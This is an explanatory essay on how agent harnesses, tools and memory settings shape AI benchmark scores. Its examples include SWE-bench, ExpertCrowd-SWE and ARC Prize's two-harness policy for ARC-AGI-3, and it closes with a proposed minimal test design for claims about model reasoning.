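Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a Harness Card, which describes the running environment, tools, context, scheduling, logging, checks and permissions. Readers could then see how the conditions behind two scores differed, but not how those differences affected the scores. Cards for harnesses X and Y, for example, would not have shown that X suits model A. Some details, such as the encrypted summaries in Codex, can't go on a card at all. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop developers from picking a harness that favors their model. For claims about models, they therefore also ask for either one harness for all models or a grid of at least two models and two harnesses. Disclosure seems a reasonable minimum, because it takes little effort and every other approach needs it.

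The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran many models in one general harness, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this should be the default way to compare models. They propose releasing numbered versions of a common harness and not directly comparing scores from different versions. They liken the harness to a wind tunnel, which keeps the airflow constant so that only the wing varies. The analogy is imperfect because developers train models in particular harnesses, so a common harness may suit some models better than others. Zhu and colleagues raise a similar objection to using Claude Code or Codex as the common harness, since other companies' models would be tested in a harness that wasn't designed for them.

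A shared harness can preserve a comparison between models even when it lowers every score. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in a specialized harness and 34% in the leaderboard's general one. GPT-5 scored 46% in the specialized harness and 12% in the general one. Sonnet led by 22 points in both, although the general harness badly understated what either model could do.

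ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model its provider's native tools, which avoids handicapping a model with unfamiliar commands. Claude models get a command line and an editing tool, GPT-6 Astra gets a shell and edits files with patches, and Gemini gets seven tools. Vrdoljak and colleagues, who ran the test, say that part of a gap between models could therefore reflect the design of their tools. Other conditions also differed, such as the output limit, which was 128,000 tokens for Claude and 64,000 for Astra. The team also replaced attempts that hit the step or output limit, including 55 by Gemini and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5, which may have favored models that often hit the limits. The team plans to rerun every model with a single shared tool, which would help show how much of the 35-point spread depends on the tools.

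In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) evaluate the whole agent. Their agents had to find and operate specialist models for four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' redshifts from images. The researchers varied the information the agent received, whether it wrote out and kept its reasoning, how strongly it was prompted to check its work, the time limit and the model's size. This gave 432 configurations for each task.

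About 54% of the variation among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Information had the largest effect of the five settings, ahead of time and model size. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Asking agents to verify their answers barely changed how much they checked, but giving them a verification tool changed it substantially.

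These results are useful to someone setting up an agent, but they are weak evidence of how the next model will perform, or how the same model will perform in another company's harness. The order of importance also depends on how widely each factor was varied. Information ranged from nothing extra to a full recipe for the task, while the models were three sizes from one Qwen family.

Much of the disagreement goes away when each approach is matched to the claim it can support. Testing the model and harness together as one agent suits a customer, while running every model in the same harness suits a comparison of models under stated conditions. A model's native tools are a good starting point for finding the most it can do, but testers should try other setups too.

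### ARC Prize's two harnesses

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, began with a single common harness and now reports two kinds of result. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, and the score compares how many actions the model and human players take. The Decoder reports that the official leaderboard originally excluded custom harnesses because ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than that of the people who built a system around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

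In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness understated the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with an official score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two scores came from different harnesses and apparently from different sets of games, so they don't show which model is better.

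ARC Prize's current policy allows two harnesses, whose results are reported separately and clearly labeled. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting the history. Code execution and web search are off by default, and ARC Prize must declare any exception. It avoids search because queries could leak the private tasks. It runs each test once. Results from custom harnesses go on a Community Leaderboard, where ARC Prize verifies few entries.

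The table gives the scores on the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

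The policy caps each run at $10,000, but these runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

Neither harness provided code or search, so the gap between their scores comes from how each one passed Astra's earlier work back to it at each step. Reasoning effort also seems to matter more in the Standard harness, where it moved the score by 45 points, than in the Provider Adapter, where it moved the score by 3. The details are uncertain because these are single runs. Oddly, Astra scored almost 18 points higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort.

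ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only the notes it decides to keep. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so discarding that reasoning tests them under unnatural conditions. The Standard result is useful for comparing models in one fixed harness, while the Provider Adapter result comes closer to the best Astra can do. Reporting both seems right, because deciding what to write down is arguably part of reasoning, but a model trained with its reasoning retained is at a disadvantage when that reasoning is discarded.

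ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote one program to plan routes and others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, because its human players had no code interpreter.

Tools don't guarantee a high score. On the public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 5.2% for an OpenClaw harness with memory and code execution. It lists 95.3% for a harness that ARC Prize designed to include as much human intelligence as possible. The entries may use different models, so the difference in scores may not be due to the harnesses alone.

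The newest models score so close to the maximum that the test can barely separate them. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scores 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the provider adapter to reach 100%.

### The smallest test of a claim about reasoning

Suppose someone wants to show that model A reasons better than model B on a set of 100 problems. A minimal test would run both models in two harnesses, with three tool settings: no tools, a code interpreter, and a code interpreter with web search. Running each combination twice takes $2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ runs of the set, or 2,400 attempts. That is less than a third of the number of attempts in MedicalHarness.

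Testing each model in each harness helps avoid mistaking a lead that depends on one pairing of model and harness for a general one. The harnesses should differ substantially, and if one model has a harness that suits it, the other should too. The models' native harnesses would be a natural choice if each accepts the other model. If model A scores higher in both harnesses, we can rule out the pattern in the hypothetical example, although a third harness could still reverse the order.

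The repeated runs rule out luck as the explanation for a large lead. With a 13% flip rate, A's average lead at each tool setting would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so the test would detect a true 5-point lead about four times in five. Interactions are harder to detect, because A's leads in the two harnesses would have to differ by about 10 points to be detected as reliably.

Rerunning the same problems doesn't measure how much the result would change with different ones. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was two to ten times the uncertainty from reruns. For a claim about physics or programming in general, money is therefore better spent on more problems than on a third or fourth run.

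If the budget curves level off before the cap, neither model lost because it ran out of tokens or time. The evaluator can draw these curves from the logs without extra runs.

Turning the tools on and off tests whether model A's lead depends on them. If A leads by 10 points without tools and the lead disappears with an interpreter, it probably came from A being better at calculation. If the lead appears only with an interpreter, A is better at solving problems by writing programs, which may not be the kind of reasoning in question. Testing search separately shows whether the lead depends on finding information. A lead of similar size in all three settings is the best evidence for a difference in reasoning, but not conclusive, because A could be better at arithmetic without tools and better at programming with them.

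Reading the logs can rule out causes that can't be seen in the scores, such as copied answers, refusals, broken tools and correct answers in the wrong format. The evaluator should also report how often each agent gave any answer. For the remaining failures, a specialist who doesn't know which model made each attempt can judge whether the approach was wrong or the agent made a mistake in carrying out a good one.

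A log may show a failure without showing its cause. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to see how the two models had played. OpenAI followed up by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and at first the model didn't seem very intelligent. OpenAI could tell how much of the confusion came from the harness only after it changed the memory settings and ran the games again.
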